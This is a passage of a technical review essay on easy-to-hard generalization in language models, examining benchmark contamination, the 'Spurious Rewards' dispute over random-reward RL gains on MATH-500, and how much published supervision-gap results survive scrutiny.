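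The protection against memorized instances comes from a comparison of sizes. Srivastava and colleagues estimate that each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. If a training corpus contained fewer than 10¹² of them and the test drew problems uniformly at random, the chance of drawing one from the corpus would be

P(match) < 10¹² / 10¹⁵ = 0.001

The bound is much weaker for small problems. There are only 288 completed four-by-four Sudoku grids, so a model could have encountered them all, but there are far too many nine-by-nine grids for that. Models scored 80–90% on the small grids and below 10% on the large ones. Most of that gap is probably due to difficulty, but any recall would also raise the score on the small grids and make the decline look steeper. Leaked hard contest problems have the opposite effect, making the decline look shallower.

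A large set of instances can also include many that barely differ. BeyondBench varies the letters that label the pegs in the Tower of Hanoi, but changing a label does not change the sequence of moves.

Srivastava and colleagues go too far when they argue that their results show inflated scores on fixed benchmarks. They report that models with over 90% on GSM8K achieve only about 50% on generated tasks, but the comparison uses their hardest tasks, including Sudoku and other puzzles that need extensive search. GSM8K contains school arithmetic, so a model could show the same gap without any exposure to GSM8K.

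### More steps or a missing idea

A level-18 LinearDepth problem needs the same operations as a level-5 problem, only more of them. Other problems are hard because the familiar method doesn't work, however carefully one applies it. OMEGA includes tests of this kind. In one, the training problems ask for the roots of polynomials that can be solved by trying out fractions. A test problem then asks for the real root of

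*x*⁵ + 10*x*³ + 20*x* − 4 = 0

No fraction solves this equation. The substitution *x* = *t* − 2/*t* turns it into a quadratic in *t*⁵, and the root is ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196. The solution is short, but someone who knew only how to test fractions would never find it.

Training helped very little on problems like this. In most of OMEGA's tests of new methods, accuracy stayed near zero. On a test about the rank of a matrix, training on familiar problems lowered accuracy by 30 points from a starting level of 70%. In DELTA's bouncing-object task, accuracy also stayed near zero when the test called for something qualitatively different, such as starting conditions that make an object repeat the same path forever. The models were small and had limited training, so larger ones might not fail in the same way. Still, the results show that a model can improve greatly on longer problems without improving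 on problems that need a new idea. A difficulty setting that counts steps, digits or objects measures only improvement on longer problems.

Research problems often combine both kinds of difficulty. Mordig and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic tasks leave out the ambiguity and varied language of real problems. Generating problems also requires a program that can calculate the answer, or at least check it, which rules out the tasks for which easy-to-hard training would be most useful.

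A public test can still be contaminated when the training problems are generated. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on generated mathematics problems and then tested them on MATH. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. Qwen may have learned more from the generated problems, or the training may have brought out knowledge of MATH that it already had. Testing on problems generated after Qwen's release could distinguish these explanations. Wu and colleagues built such a set, RandomCalculation, to investigate similar gains from random rewards.

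## A disputed case: random rewards that raised mathematics scores

Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025) that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got much better at competition mathematics after RLVR with rewards assigned at random. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. If training on them can raise a score on hard problems, a higher score after training on easy problems does not show that the model learned anything from the easy data.

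Shao and colleagues think that training with random rewards raised mathematics scores by strengthening useful habits from pretraining, while Wu and colleagues think that it helped the model retrieve memorized answers.

### Gains from rewards without information

Shao and colleagues trained copies of the model on the same mathematics problems with GRPO, changing only the reward rule. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. Before training, it solved 49.4% of MATH-500 with Qwen's official prompt.

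| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Matching the reference answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Matching the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 points |
| Wrong answer | Matching that most common answer, on problems where it was wrong | 24.1 points |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Format | Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

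Other model families did not respond this way. OLMo2-7B made significant gains only with correct answers. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct improved with informative rewards but generally not with random or wrong ones.

Random rewards in place of easy data would have an SGR of 21.4/29.1, or about 0.74, which is within the range Hase and colleagues reported for real easy data. They used different models and training methods, so their results may have a different cause, but a high SGR can evidently arise without any useful supervision.

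An experimenter can check for this by training another copy on the easy problems with random rewards. Suppose training on the easy problems with correct rewards raised Qwen's score to 75%. SGR would be 25.6/29.1, or 0.88, if measured from the untrained model's 49.4%, but 4.2/7.7, or 0.55, if measured from the 70.8% that the model reached with random rewards. The second figure is a better estimate of what the correct answers to the easy problems contributed.

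### A habit of writing code

Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run programs. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, made up the output 10.816653826391969, and correctly answered 3√13. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to as much as 95.6%.

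Based on the published figures, the model answered 78 more of the 500 problems correctly after 150 training steps with random rewards. It switched from words to code on 142 problems, and its accuracy on those rose from 24% to 69%, a net gain of 64 correct answers. On the 268 problems where it used code both before and after training, it had nine fewer correct answers.

Shao and colleagues also made the untrained model begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised its score by 15 points to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points. This is good evidence that code helps Qwen and that a large part of the gain was available without training.

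Code does not explain all of the gains, however. When Shao and colleagues rewarded only responses without Python, the gain from the format reward disappeared, but rewarding wrong answers still raised scores on MATH-500. They suggest that training also encouraged other useful behaviour, such as less repetition.

A response in code can still contain a recalled answer. Wu and colleagues found valid Python in some of Qwen's correct answers to truncated benchmark problems. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, but stopped using code when they retold the problems as different stories. Its accuracy with new numbers suggests that Qwen had learned a method, and the loss of code in the retold problems suggests that its use of the method depended on familiar wording. Pretraining on worked solutions to benchmark problems could explain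 both.

### How much of the gain came from the prompt

Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and questioned the model's score before training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a base model that had not been trained on conversations formatted with a chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message begins and ends. The official template considerably lowered its score. Without the template, the model solved 72.2% of MATH-500.

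Adding the reported gains to the 49.4% baseline gives 70.8% after training with random rewards and 78.5% after training with correct ones. The random rewards therefore did little more than restore a score that the model could already reach with a plainer prompt. Correct rewards raised the result to about six points above that score. The comparison is approximate because the two studies did not use identical evaluation settings.

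*Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the original work, reports that a prompt of irrelevant placeholder text improved Qwen's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who reviewed the claims of several reinforcement learning papers, argue that a training method said to improve reasoning should at least beat ordinary prompting, which requires no training.

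The choice of prompt matters just as much in an easy-to-hard experiment. The supervision gap on MATH-500 is 29.1 points if the unsupervised score is 49.4%, but 6.3 points if it is 72.2%, so most of the apparent learning disappears. But a better prompt could help the model either recall answers or work them out, so the size of the prompt effect does not show whether the model memorized them.

### RandomCalculation

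To remove recall, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems. Each problem combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The resulting test, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4)/(19/5) − 35³) + 81²

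The answer is 8586.00036544592. A model would almost never match so many decimals, so a reward of 1 for an exact answer and 0 otherwise would give it very little to learn from. Wu and colleagues instead gave partial credit for a model's answer *a* when the true answer was *b*:

reward = 1 − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|*a* − *b*| / (|*b*| + *c*), 1)

Here *c* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer 1% too high in this example would earn about 0.495. A model that ignored the middle term and answered 8586 would earn more than 0.999, so a model can earn a high reward without carrying out every step.

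Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 for training and 300 for validation for each length. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. With random and wrong-answer rewards, training was unstable and produced small gains at best, which faded as the problems went from five steps to ten. When they reversed the correct reward, performance quickly collapsed.

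They conclude that contamination caused the gains on MATH-500. They argue that if Qwen's mathematical ability were responsible, the same random rewards should also raise scores on uncontaminated problems.

That conclusion also assumes that the clean problems can benefit from the same habits. Writing a program helps with a competition problem because it organizes the solution, and the remaining calculation is often simple. In RandomCalculation the solution is already laid out and the calculation is the hard part, so writing Python that the model cannot run helps little. Shao and colleagues could therefore expect random rewards to fail on this test even if Qwen had never memorized a MATH problem.

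Other differences between the two experiments further weaken the comparison. In the MATH-500 runs, the model trained on a broad collection of problems and received a reward of 0 or 1, and the researchers measured accuracy. In the RandomCalculation runs, it trained on 700 problems of a single type, the correct reward allowed partial credit, and the researchers plotted reward. The RandomCalculation experiment is strong evidence that correct rewards can improve performance on unseen arithmetic, but much weaker evidence about why random rewards raised scores on MATH-500.

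Wu and colleagues also compared Qwen's responses before and after training, using ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of one text appears in the same order in another. After training with random rewards, the similarity was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on both lengths of RandomCalculation. They take the higher figure as a sign of memorized responses. But two correct solutions to a competition problem may share a lot of standard wording, whereas one different intermediate result in a long calculation changes most of the numbers after it. Comparing two responses to the same problem from Qwen before this training would show how similar its responses already were.

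### How chance could favour likely answers

GRPO normalizes the rewards for each problem so that they average zero. If a model is usually right, most of the responses that random rewards reinforce will be correct, but so will most of the ones they discourage, so the two effects should cancel on average. Shao and colleagues proposed that they don't cancel because of clipping, which limits how far each update can change the model.

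Suppose a token had probability *p* when the model generated its attempts and has probability *p*′ partway through the update. Clipping stops training from reinforcing the token once *p*′/*p* exceeds 1 + ε, and from discouraging it once *p*′/*p* falls below 1 − ε. Between these limits, random reinforcement and discouragement cancel on average. Above the upper limit only discouragement remains, which lowers the token's probability, and below the lower limit only reinforcement remains, which raises it.

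Both teams give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85 when ε is 0.2, which puts the limits at 0.68 and 1.02. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the token can never reach the upper limit, but it can fall below the lower one and receive an upward push. A token at 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024 and can easily cross either. Over many updates, clipping could therefore favour what the model was already likely to write.

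Wu and colleagues apply this to memorized answers, which tend to have high probabilities. In ten-step RandomCalculation problems, a typical token has a probability of about 0.5, with limits of 0.4 and 0.6. They argue that updates seldom move the probability outside this range, so random rewards have almost no net effect.

The contrast is less sharp than they suggest. A token at 0.85 also receives no net push until it falls below 0.68, the same 20% drop as from 0.5 to 0.4. A high probability doesn't show that an answer was memorized, because the first line of a familiar program can be just as likely. The mechanism would therefore work for a habit of writing code as well as for recall.

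In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) question whether clipping matters at all. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. By contrast, Shao and colleagues had found a gain of about 21 points with clipping and no reliable gain without it, although some of their unclipped runs also reached high scores by chance.

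Chen and colleagues also calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction, but this compares only their sizes, not their directions. With random rewards the ordinary part averages zero, so a much smaller correction could still add up over hundreds of steps if its direction is consistent. The conflicting experiments are therefore a better reason to doubt the clipping explanation. In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues kept that explanation but added that large gains from random rewards need not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

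### Stronger models and easier training problems

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards help models that already solve most of the training problems. They calculate how much of the signal in favour of correct responses is lost when rewards are random. If *n* of *G* attempts are correct, the average loss is

*n*(*G* − *n*) / *G*

For 16 attempts, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 3 when 12 are. But in each case correct rewards would have supplied a signal equal to that loss, so random rewards lose the whole signal on average, whether the model is strong or weak. The calculation can explain why the scores of strong models fluctuate less during training, but not why they rise.

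Chen and colleagues also report a gain outside the Qwen family. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of unclipped training with random rewards. The unclipped run collapsed soon after step 150, but a run with clipping made similar gains. The researchers conclude that contamination does not account for such gains, though they note that the model's base and its teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500. The result shows that the effect is not unique to Qwen, but it cannot rule out recall of test problems.

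Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not make comparable gains in their runs. This is a better argument against contamination as the whole explanation. Exposure alone is evidently not enough to produce the gains, though the smaller model may also have memorized less.

When the researchers replaced the usual training problems with harder ones from past AIME contests, random rewards no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its validation accuracy fluctuated without a clear trend. If an experimenter compared only these two runs, easy problems would seem to transfer better than hard ones, even though neither run gave the model any information about correct answers. A random-reward control therefore has to use the same training problems as the run it checks.

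### Searching for recall inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues looked for the cause in the internal workings of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the original model with versions that Shao and colleagues had trained on uninformative or wrong rewards. They labelled a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards, and looked for parts of the network that handled these questions differently from others.

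The researchers first measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probabilities to a text. As Qwen trained on wrong rewards, its perplexity on the MATH-500 answers fell, while its perplexity on the full text of questions and answers rose. For Llama and OLMo, both measures rose. On LiveMathBench, which the researchers used as a clean control, Qwen's perplexity stayed high. These results fit a model that is getting better at producing particular answers but not at modelling the text around them.

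Yan and colleagues then copied activations from the trained model into the original one, one layer at a time, to see which layers would restore the correct answers. The results pointed to layers 18 to 20, especially their feed-forward blocks, which researchers often treat as stores of knowledge. The team called these layers the anchor. They then restored the original weights in parts of the trained model and measured its accuracy on the questions labelled as leaked.

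| Version of the model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 50% |
| After spurious-reward training | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 restored | 86% | 72% |
| Trained, with layers 21–22 restored | 92% | 78% |

Restoring layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on Minerva Math. The same change had almost no effect on questions whose results had not shifted during training, and none on LiveMathBench. These layers contribute to the gain but do not produce it alone, since a model with only layers 18 to 22 from the trained version scored 46% on the Minerva group, below the original model.

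The layers may not be retrieving memorized answers. By definition, the original model had failed every question in the leaked group, yet it solved 78% of the MATH-500 questions in this test, so it must already have been able to answer many of them under some conditions. If a model has an even chance of solving a question on each attempt, it will fail once and then succeed a quarter of the time without any training. A better response format would also move questions into the group. The label therefore identifies questions on which the result changed, whether or not they appeared in the training data.

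This matters most for Minerva Math. Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated because Qwen's score on it changed so much, but Qwen had recited almost none of its problems in the completion test by Wu and colleagues. Qwen might have trained on reworded versions, which that test would miss, or it might have become better at presenting answers to questions it could already solve. If it had not seen the Minerva questions, spurious rewards can produce a large gain without contamination. Yan and colleagues also counted a Minerva question as solved if either of two attempts succeeded, but used one attempt for MATH-500, so the sizes of the two shifts are not directly comparable.

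Their last experiment weakened selected neurons in layer 19, but only when a detector classified a question as leaked. The detector flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions that had gone from wrong to right, and the intervention made the model fail 19 of the 128. It flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and none of 100 LiveMathBench problems. Scores on those two tests stayed the same because the intervention was never applied to their questions. The model had answered all 128 MATH-500 questions correctly before the intervention, so any disturbance could only lower its score. The experiment is evidence that some of the correct answers depend on these neurons, but only weak evidence that the neurons are specific to memorized material.

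### Which parts of each explanation hold up

The template effect has the firmest support. Most of the 21-point gain from random rewards brought Qwen back to a score it could reach without training, and the later studies don't contradict this. Shao and colleagues are also right that a change in how Qwen answers can raise the score, since simply making it start with Python did so. Neither finding depends on whether Qwen had memorized MATH-500.

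Wu and colleagues' separate completion test gives strong evidence that the model had memorized many of the problems. Their case that this memorization caused the gain is weaker. The best evidence for it may be Shao and colleagues' own comparison of two tests. On AIME 2024, wrong and random rewards each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which postdates the model's training data, correct rewards kept a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

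These are problems of the same kind from the same contest, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of RandomCalculation. But a ten-point gain is only about three problems. The 2025 problems may also have been harder for the model, leaving fewer that it could solve by using a better format or writing a program. Recall probably contributed to the gains on older tests, but the evidence does not show how much.

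It is still unclear whether clipping explains the gains from random rewards. Chen and colleagues also cite Oertell and colleagues (2025), who found that training on random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse. Because results vary so much between runs, a single successful run is poor evidence for any mechanism.

Researchers could test whether recall or habit explains the gains by repeating the training and testing on several hundred competition problems that match MATH-500 in difficulty and style but were published after Qwen's cutoff. They would need to measure the untrained model with its best simple prompt and repeat the training several times with each kind of reward. If random rewards raised scores on the old problems but not on the new ones, recall would be the likely cause. If scores rose equally on both, habits and format would be the more likely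 cause.

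## How far the published easy-to-hard results survive

The main easy-to-hard experiments tested models on public problems, so none of them can fully rule out recall. Their published figures still put an upper limit on how much recall could have contributed, and some also show that a result was smaller or less certain than the study's summary suggests.

### How precise the high recovery rates are

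Hase and colleagues gave Meta's base model Llama-2-70B up to ten solved examples and tested it on hard questions from four benchmarks. These were ARC, which contains American school science questions; MMLU, from which they took high-school and college questions in science, mathematics and computing; StrategyQA, which contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require several facts to answer; and GSM8K. They repeated each experiment with five random draws of examples.

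| Benchmark | Easy data | Hard data | Hard test items | SGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Grades 3–5 | Grade 8 | 1,588 | 0.96 | 0.86 to 1.06 |
| ARC | Lowest expert rating | Highest expert rating | 1,588 | 0.98 | 0.62 to 1.34 |
| ARC | Remembering, understanding | Analysing, evaluating | 1,588 | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| MMLU | High school | College | 603 | 0.97 | 0.38 to 1.56 |
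| StrategyQA | 1–2 facts | 4–5 facts | 427 | 0.72 | −0.21 to 1.65 |
| GSM8K | 2–3 steps | 6–11 steps | 333 | 0.79 | 0.19 to 1.39 |

The study's summary, that easy data recovers 70% to 100% of the supervision gap, describes the point estimates. Only two of the six intervals lie wholly above 0.7, both for ARC. The significance tests check whether SGR differs from zero, meaning whether easy examples help at all. For MMLU and StrategyQA the p-value was 0.0788, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

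The intervals are wide because SGR often divides one small gain by another. When the examples and test questions came from all levels of difficulty, the examples raised accuracy from 85.9% to 91.8% on ARC and from 48.3% to 56.8% on MMLU.

### How much recall it would take

Suppose that easy training recovers the whole gap on exposed items, so their SGR is 1. If *m* is the measured SGR and *S* the SGR on clean items, the exposed items' share of the total gain from hard training must be

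*w* = (*m* − *S*) / (1 − *S*)

If the clean SGR on ARC were only 0.5, exposed items would have to supply 92% of the gain from hard training to produce the published 0.96. The corresponding share is 94% for MMLU, 58% for GSM8K and 44% for StrategyQA. Results for larger gaps in difficulty are easier to overturn. SGR on college questions was 0.74 with eighth-grade examples and 0.57 with third-grade ones, and exposed items would need to supply only 48% and 14% of the gain, respectively, to produce those results from a clean SGR of 0.5.

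A share of 92% is high but possible, because ARC has been public since 2018. If the model had trained on every item, *w* would be 1 and the experiment would provide no evidence about clean questions.

Comparing model sizes gives some independent evidence that recall did not lift a low clean SGR to nearly 100%. Bordt and colleagues found that the same leak raises scores less in smaller models, so if recall had done this in the largest model, the smallest should have shown a lower SGR. Instead, SGR on MMLU was near 100% for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. But with intervals as wide as the one for MMLU, a moderate difference between sizes could have gone unnoticed.

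The result also held when Hase and colleagues replaced the prompt examples with light fine-tuning on 160 problems. SGR stayed between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA. This would be evidence against recall of leaked answers only if leakage inflates scores more under prompting than under fine-tuning, which Burns and colleagues conjectured but did not test.

GSM8K is a weaker case. The study used 8,792 GSM8K problems, but the benchmark's test set has only 1,319, so about 85% came from the public training set, which model developers have no reason to keep out of their data. The baseline is also very low. Across all levels, Llama-2-70B scored 4.8% with no examples and 56.2% with eight. Much of that gap may come from learning how to lay out an answer, which a model can learn equally well from easy or hard examples.

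Exposure probably produced a high SGR on StrategyQA. Qwen-72B, which appears to have trained on the benchmark's worked reasoning, scored about 85% on hard questions after either easy or hard examples and at most 67% with no examples, so its SGR was close to 1. A model that recalls exposed items after any training would show this pattern. The examples also included written reasoning, which the baseline lacked, and this could explain part of the jump. Llama-2-70B and Mixtral never exceeded 67% in the same comparison, so they show no similar sign of having trained on the benchmark.

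### What trivially simple examples can rule out

Hase and colleagues had ChatGPT write trivial questions for their format control, such as what people use to wash dishes, with a broom, a shovel, soap and a hammer as the options. The best set of real examples did significantly better than the other prompts in three of four comparisons.

The control doesn't rule out recall, because the test questions and any prior exposure the model had to them were the same for every prompt. Suppose accuracy was 50% after trivial examples and 56% after real science questions. Either better reasoning or better cueing of memorized answers could explain the six-point difference.

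To test whether recall of the old answers explains the six-point advantage of real examples, an experimenter would have to change the test questions and keep the prompts. If the full advantage remained on newly written questions, recall could not be the cause. Recall would be the likely explanation if the advantage disappeared and the new questions were as hard as the old ones.

The control also showed that, on StrategyQA, hard examples did not improve Llama-2-70B's accuracy on hard questions when the prompt contained no written reasoning. That left no supervision gap for easy data to recover, so the SGR of 0.72 applies only to prompts with written reasoning.

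### Where the gains in competition mathematics occur

Sun and colleagues used harder material and far more training. They fine-tuned Llemma on MATH problems from levels 1–3 and tested it on MATH-500, the 500 problems from the benchmark's test set that Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) held out in *Let's Verify Step by Step*.

Using solutions from MetaMath, a dataset generated by ChatGPT, the 34-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% after training on easy problems and 35.4% after training on all levels. Using solutions from PRM800K, written by a base version of GPT-4, it scored 24.8% and 25.6%. The larger difference, 3.2 points, is 16 of the 500 test problems, and would be statistically significant only if one model solved a problem that the other missed in fewer than about 67 cases.

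These scores cover all five levels, so nearly half of the test problems were easy. Sun and colleagues report separate results on the hard problems for the 7-billion-parameter model. Their percentages imply the following counts out of 262.

| Training problems | MetaMath solutions | PRM800K solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–3 | 39 | 32 |
| Levels 4–5 | 40 | 34 |
| All levels | 36 | 26 |

Models trained on easy data did about as well on hard problems as models trained on hard data, which agrees with the results of Hase and colleagues. But there were so few correct answers that a real difference of several points could easily have gone undetected.

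The study's main claim concerns reward models, which score solutions instead of writing them. A process reward model judges each step, while an outcome reward model predicts whether the whole solution is correct. The researchers trained both kinds only on solutions to easy problems, then used their scores as rewards in two reinforcement learning algorithms. PPO learns from the score of each attempt, and DPO learns from pairs of better and worse attempts.

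The best 7-billion-parameter model reached 34.0%, one percentage point above the best earlier result from a model trained on all levels. The table shows how many easy and hard problems were solved, again calculated from the percentages.

| Training after fine-tuning on easy MetaMath data | Easy solved (of 238) | Hard solved (of 262) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 105 | 39 | 28.8% |
| PPO, easy questions, final-answer reward | 121 | 40 | 32.2% |
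| DPO, easy questions, process reward model | 128 | 42 | 34.0% |
| PPO, all questions, process reward model | 128 | 42 | 34.0% |
| DPO, all questions, process reward model | 118 | 28 | 29.2% |

Of the 26 additional problems that the best models solved, 23 were easy and three were hard. With PRM800K data, PPO on all questions increased the number of easy problems solved by 41 and the number of hard ones by seven. Reinforcement learning therefore raised the overall score mainly through better performance on the difficulty levels that people had supervised.

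Some of these runs used the hard questions without their answers. This is realistic, because people can often state a problem they cannot solve, but it is less strict than training on easy material alone. DPO on only the easy questions tied with PPO on all the questions for the best overall score, and adding hard questions to DPO reduced the number of hard problems solved from 42 to 28. None of the training questions came from MATH-500.

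Answers to hard problems played a small part, because the researchers used accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels to decide when to stop reinforcement learning. This gives the model far less information than training on those answers would, but someone with only easy answers could not have chosen the stopping point this way.

The solutions also came from stronger models, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which had both trained on undisclosed data that probably included many hard problems. In the easy-only runs, they supplied solutions only to easy problems and GSM8K questions, so they had little opportunity to pass on a hard test solution directly. Distillation experiments suggest that a contaminated teacher can still raise a student's score by a few points indirectly. The easy training data also contains a much more capable model's explanations, which may help more than ordinary textbook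 solutions to the same problems.

### An evaluator can remember answers too

Re-ranking gives better evidence of transfer to hard problems. The language model generates many solutions, and the reward model helps choose among their final answers. In weighted voting, each solution counts as a vote for its final answer, in proportion to the score the reward model gives it.

One level-5 problem describes a robot that takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and asks how far it travels in 90 seconds. The model gave the wrong answer, 36 metres, in 139 solutions and the correct answer, 10 metres, in 99, so a majority vote would have been wrong. The reward model gave the solutions answering 36 a total score of 11.3 and those answering 10 a total of 23.7, so weighted voting chose correctly.

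Weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem brought the 34-billion-parameter model to 52.5% on MATH-500, compared with 46.0% for a majority vote over 256 solutions. Sun and colleagues report that weighted voting had a larger advantage on hard problems, and they conclude from this that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than generators do.

Exposure could contribute here in a way it can't when a model answers only once. If a model recalls a stored answer in one attempt out of 100, the answer will appear about ten times among 1,024 solutions. It would usually lose a majority vote, but the reward models also started from Llemma, so they had the same exposure. A reward model might score the stored answer highly because it matches the training data, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

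If the overlap rate that Azerbayev and colleagues found for levels 4 and 5 applies to MATH-500, Llemma's training data contains about 28 of the 262 hard problems in that test. They detected no effect of overlap on accuracy, but they tested only the base model, so recall of these problems could still affect re-ranking.

Sun and colleagues found a similar benefit in programming. They trained Code Llama and a reward model on introductory problems from the APPS benchmark. For the 34-billion-parameter model, choosing the best of 16 programs rather than taking one raised the number of interview-level problems fully solved from 10 to 32 out of 300, and the number of competition problems from 0 to 3 out of 100. Success in a second field makes it less likely that the benefit was an accident of one benchmark, but the model may still have recalled solutions, because these problems and many of their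 solutions were also public.

### Recent exams as a test of reward models

Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 to write solutions to mathematics problems and had people label each step. Their process reward model solved 78.2% of MATH-500 by selecting among many solutions per problem. They thought it likely that some MATH problems were in GPT-4's pretraining data, and they could not guarantee that their filters had removed reworded versions from MathMix, a later set of mathematical training text. They also tested reward models on new problems.

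The researchers then collected questions from the latest Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school pupils take for college credit, and from the AMC school competitions. These exams appeared after OpenAI had compiled the pretraining data. For each question, the researchers generated 100 solutions and compared three ways of choosing an answer.

| Exam | Questions | Majority vote | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
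|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The process reward model beat majority voting by 11.6 points, more than chance would readily explain in a sample of this size. Since the questions were new, a reward model that only recognized published answers should have lost its advantage. The one gap in this control is MathMix, which included about 275 million tokens of problems and solutions that were not in the pretraining data. The researchers' assurance covers only the pretraining data, and for the control to hold, MathMix must also predate the exams.

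Lightman and colleagues also argue against recall by pointing out that their reward model often picked out correct solutions to MATH problems that the generator solved in only a few percent of attempts. They take this as a sign that the generator had not encountered those problems. But partial memorization would also produce a low success rate, since a model that loses track of a long memorized solution will usually fail, so the exam results are stronger evidence against recall.

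The exam results from Lightman and colleagues lend limited support to Sun and colleagues. Both teams trained reward models on labelled steps from PRM800K, and the exams showed that such a model still works on new questions, including some in chemistry and physics. But Lightman and colleagues trained theirs on about 12,000 MATH problems of every level, and the exam questions were not chosen to be harder than those problems. They also used GPT-4 as the base model, which is far stronger than the Llemma models that Sun and colleagues used.

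An experiment could combine the two designs by training a reward model on levels 1–3 and using it to choose among solutions to hard competition problems published after the model's training cutoff. Any benefit over majority voting could not then come from published answers in the training data.

### Supervision hidden in pretraining

New test questions cannot remove the broader leakage that concerned Burns and colleagues, which comes from pretraining on many examples of people doing similar tasks.

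A version of GPT-4 trained on labels from a model comparable to GPT-2 typically recovered about half of the performance gap on 22 language benchmarks. Adding a training term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%.

Recall affects this measure differently from SGR. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

PGR = (Weak-to-strong − Weak) / (Strong ceiling − Weak)

All the models in the study had the same pretraining data, but larger models tend to memorize more, so recall could raise the strong model's scores more than the weak model's. Suppose accuracy is 60% for the weak model, 70% for the strong model trained on weak labels and 80% for the strong model trained on correct labels, which gives a PGR of 0.5. If recall adds five points to both of the strong model's scores and nothing to the weak model's, PGR rises to 15/25, or 0.6. SGR would not change if the model could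 recall the same answers without training, because the five points would also raise the baseline and cancel out.

One of the three groups of tasks used internal OpenAI data, with labels that were not on the public web. The models had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, and Burns and colleagues found weak-to-strong generalization particularly poor on this task. Leakage in the public benchmarks could explain the contrast, but so could the task itself, because judging a preference is quite different from answering a question with one correct answer.

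The vision experiment rules out leaked labels because the stronger models, called DINO, were pretrained without category labels and so had none to recall. They outperformed their weak supervisor, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

This is good evidence that a model can improve on its supervisor's labels without having memorized the answers. It supports the general idea of elicitation, since DINO must already have learned to represent the differences between categories. A closer match to an easy-to-hard test would train DINO only on images that people classify quickly and test it on images they find ambiguous. Even then, classifying an image is very different from solving a multi-step problem.

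### Ten levels of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues produced the main result against easy-to-hard transfer. They used six public benchmarks: ARC, GSM8K, MATH, MuSR, a harder version of MMLU called MMLU-Pro, and a set of varied reasoning tasks called BBH. They ranked the problems in each benchmark by difficulty, based on the results of more than 4,000 models, and divided them into ten equal groups. They then fine-tuned seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time and tested them on the other nine.

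Training generally helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. On MMLU-Pro, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the easiest group improved on other easy groups, but the benefit faded quickly from the middle of the range upwards. On ARC, training produced almost no gain on any group. On GSM8K, transfer was moderate for Qwen models and hardly any occurred for Llama models. When the training and test groups were far apart in difficulty, fine-tuning sometimes lowered accuracy, whether the model was trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones or the reverse.

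The pattern was consistent across seven models, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Individual results are less reliable because each run used one random seed and some groups were small. Each group had about 1,200 problems in MMLU-Pro but only 132 in GSM8K and 76 in MuSR. In MuSR, one answer changes a group's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points.

### Why the studies disagree

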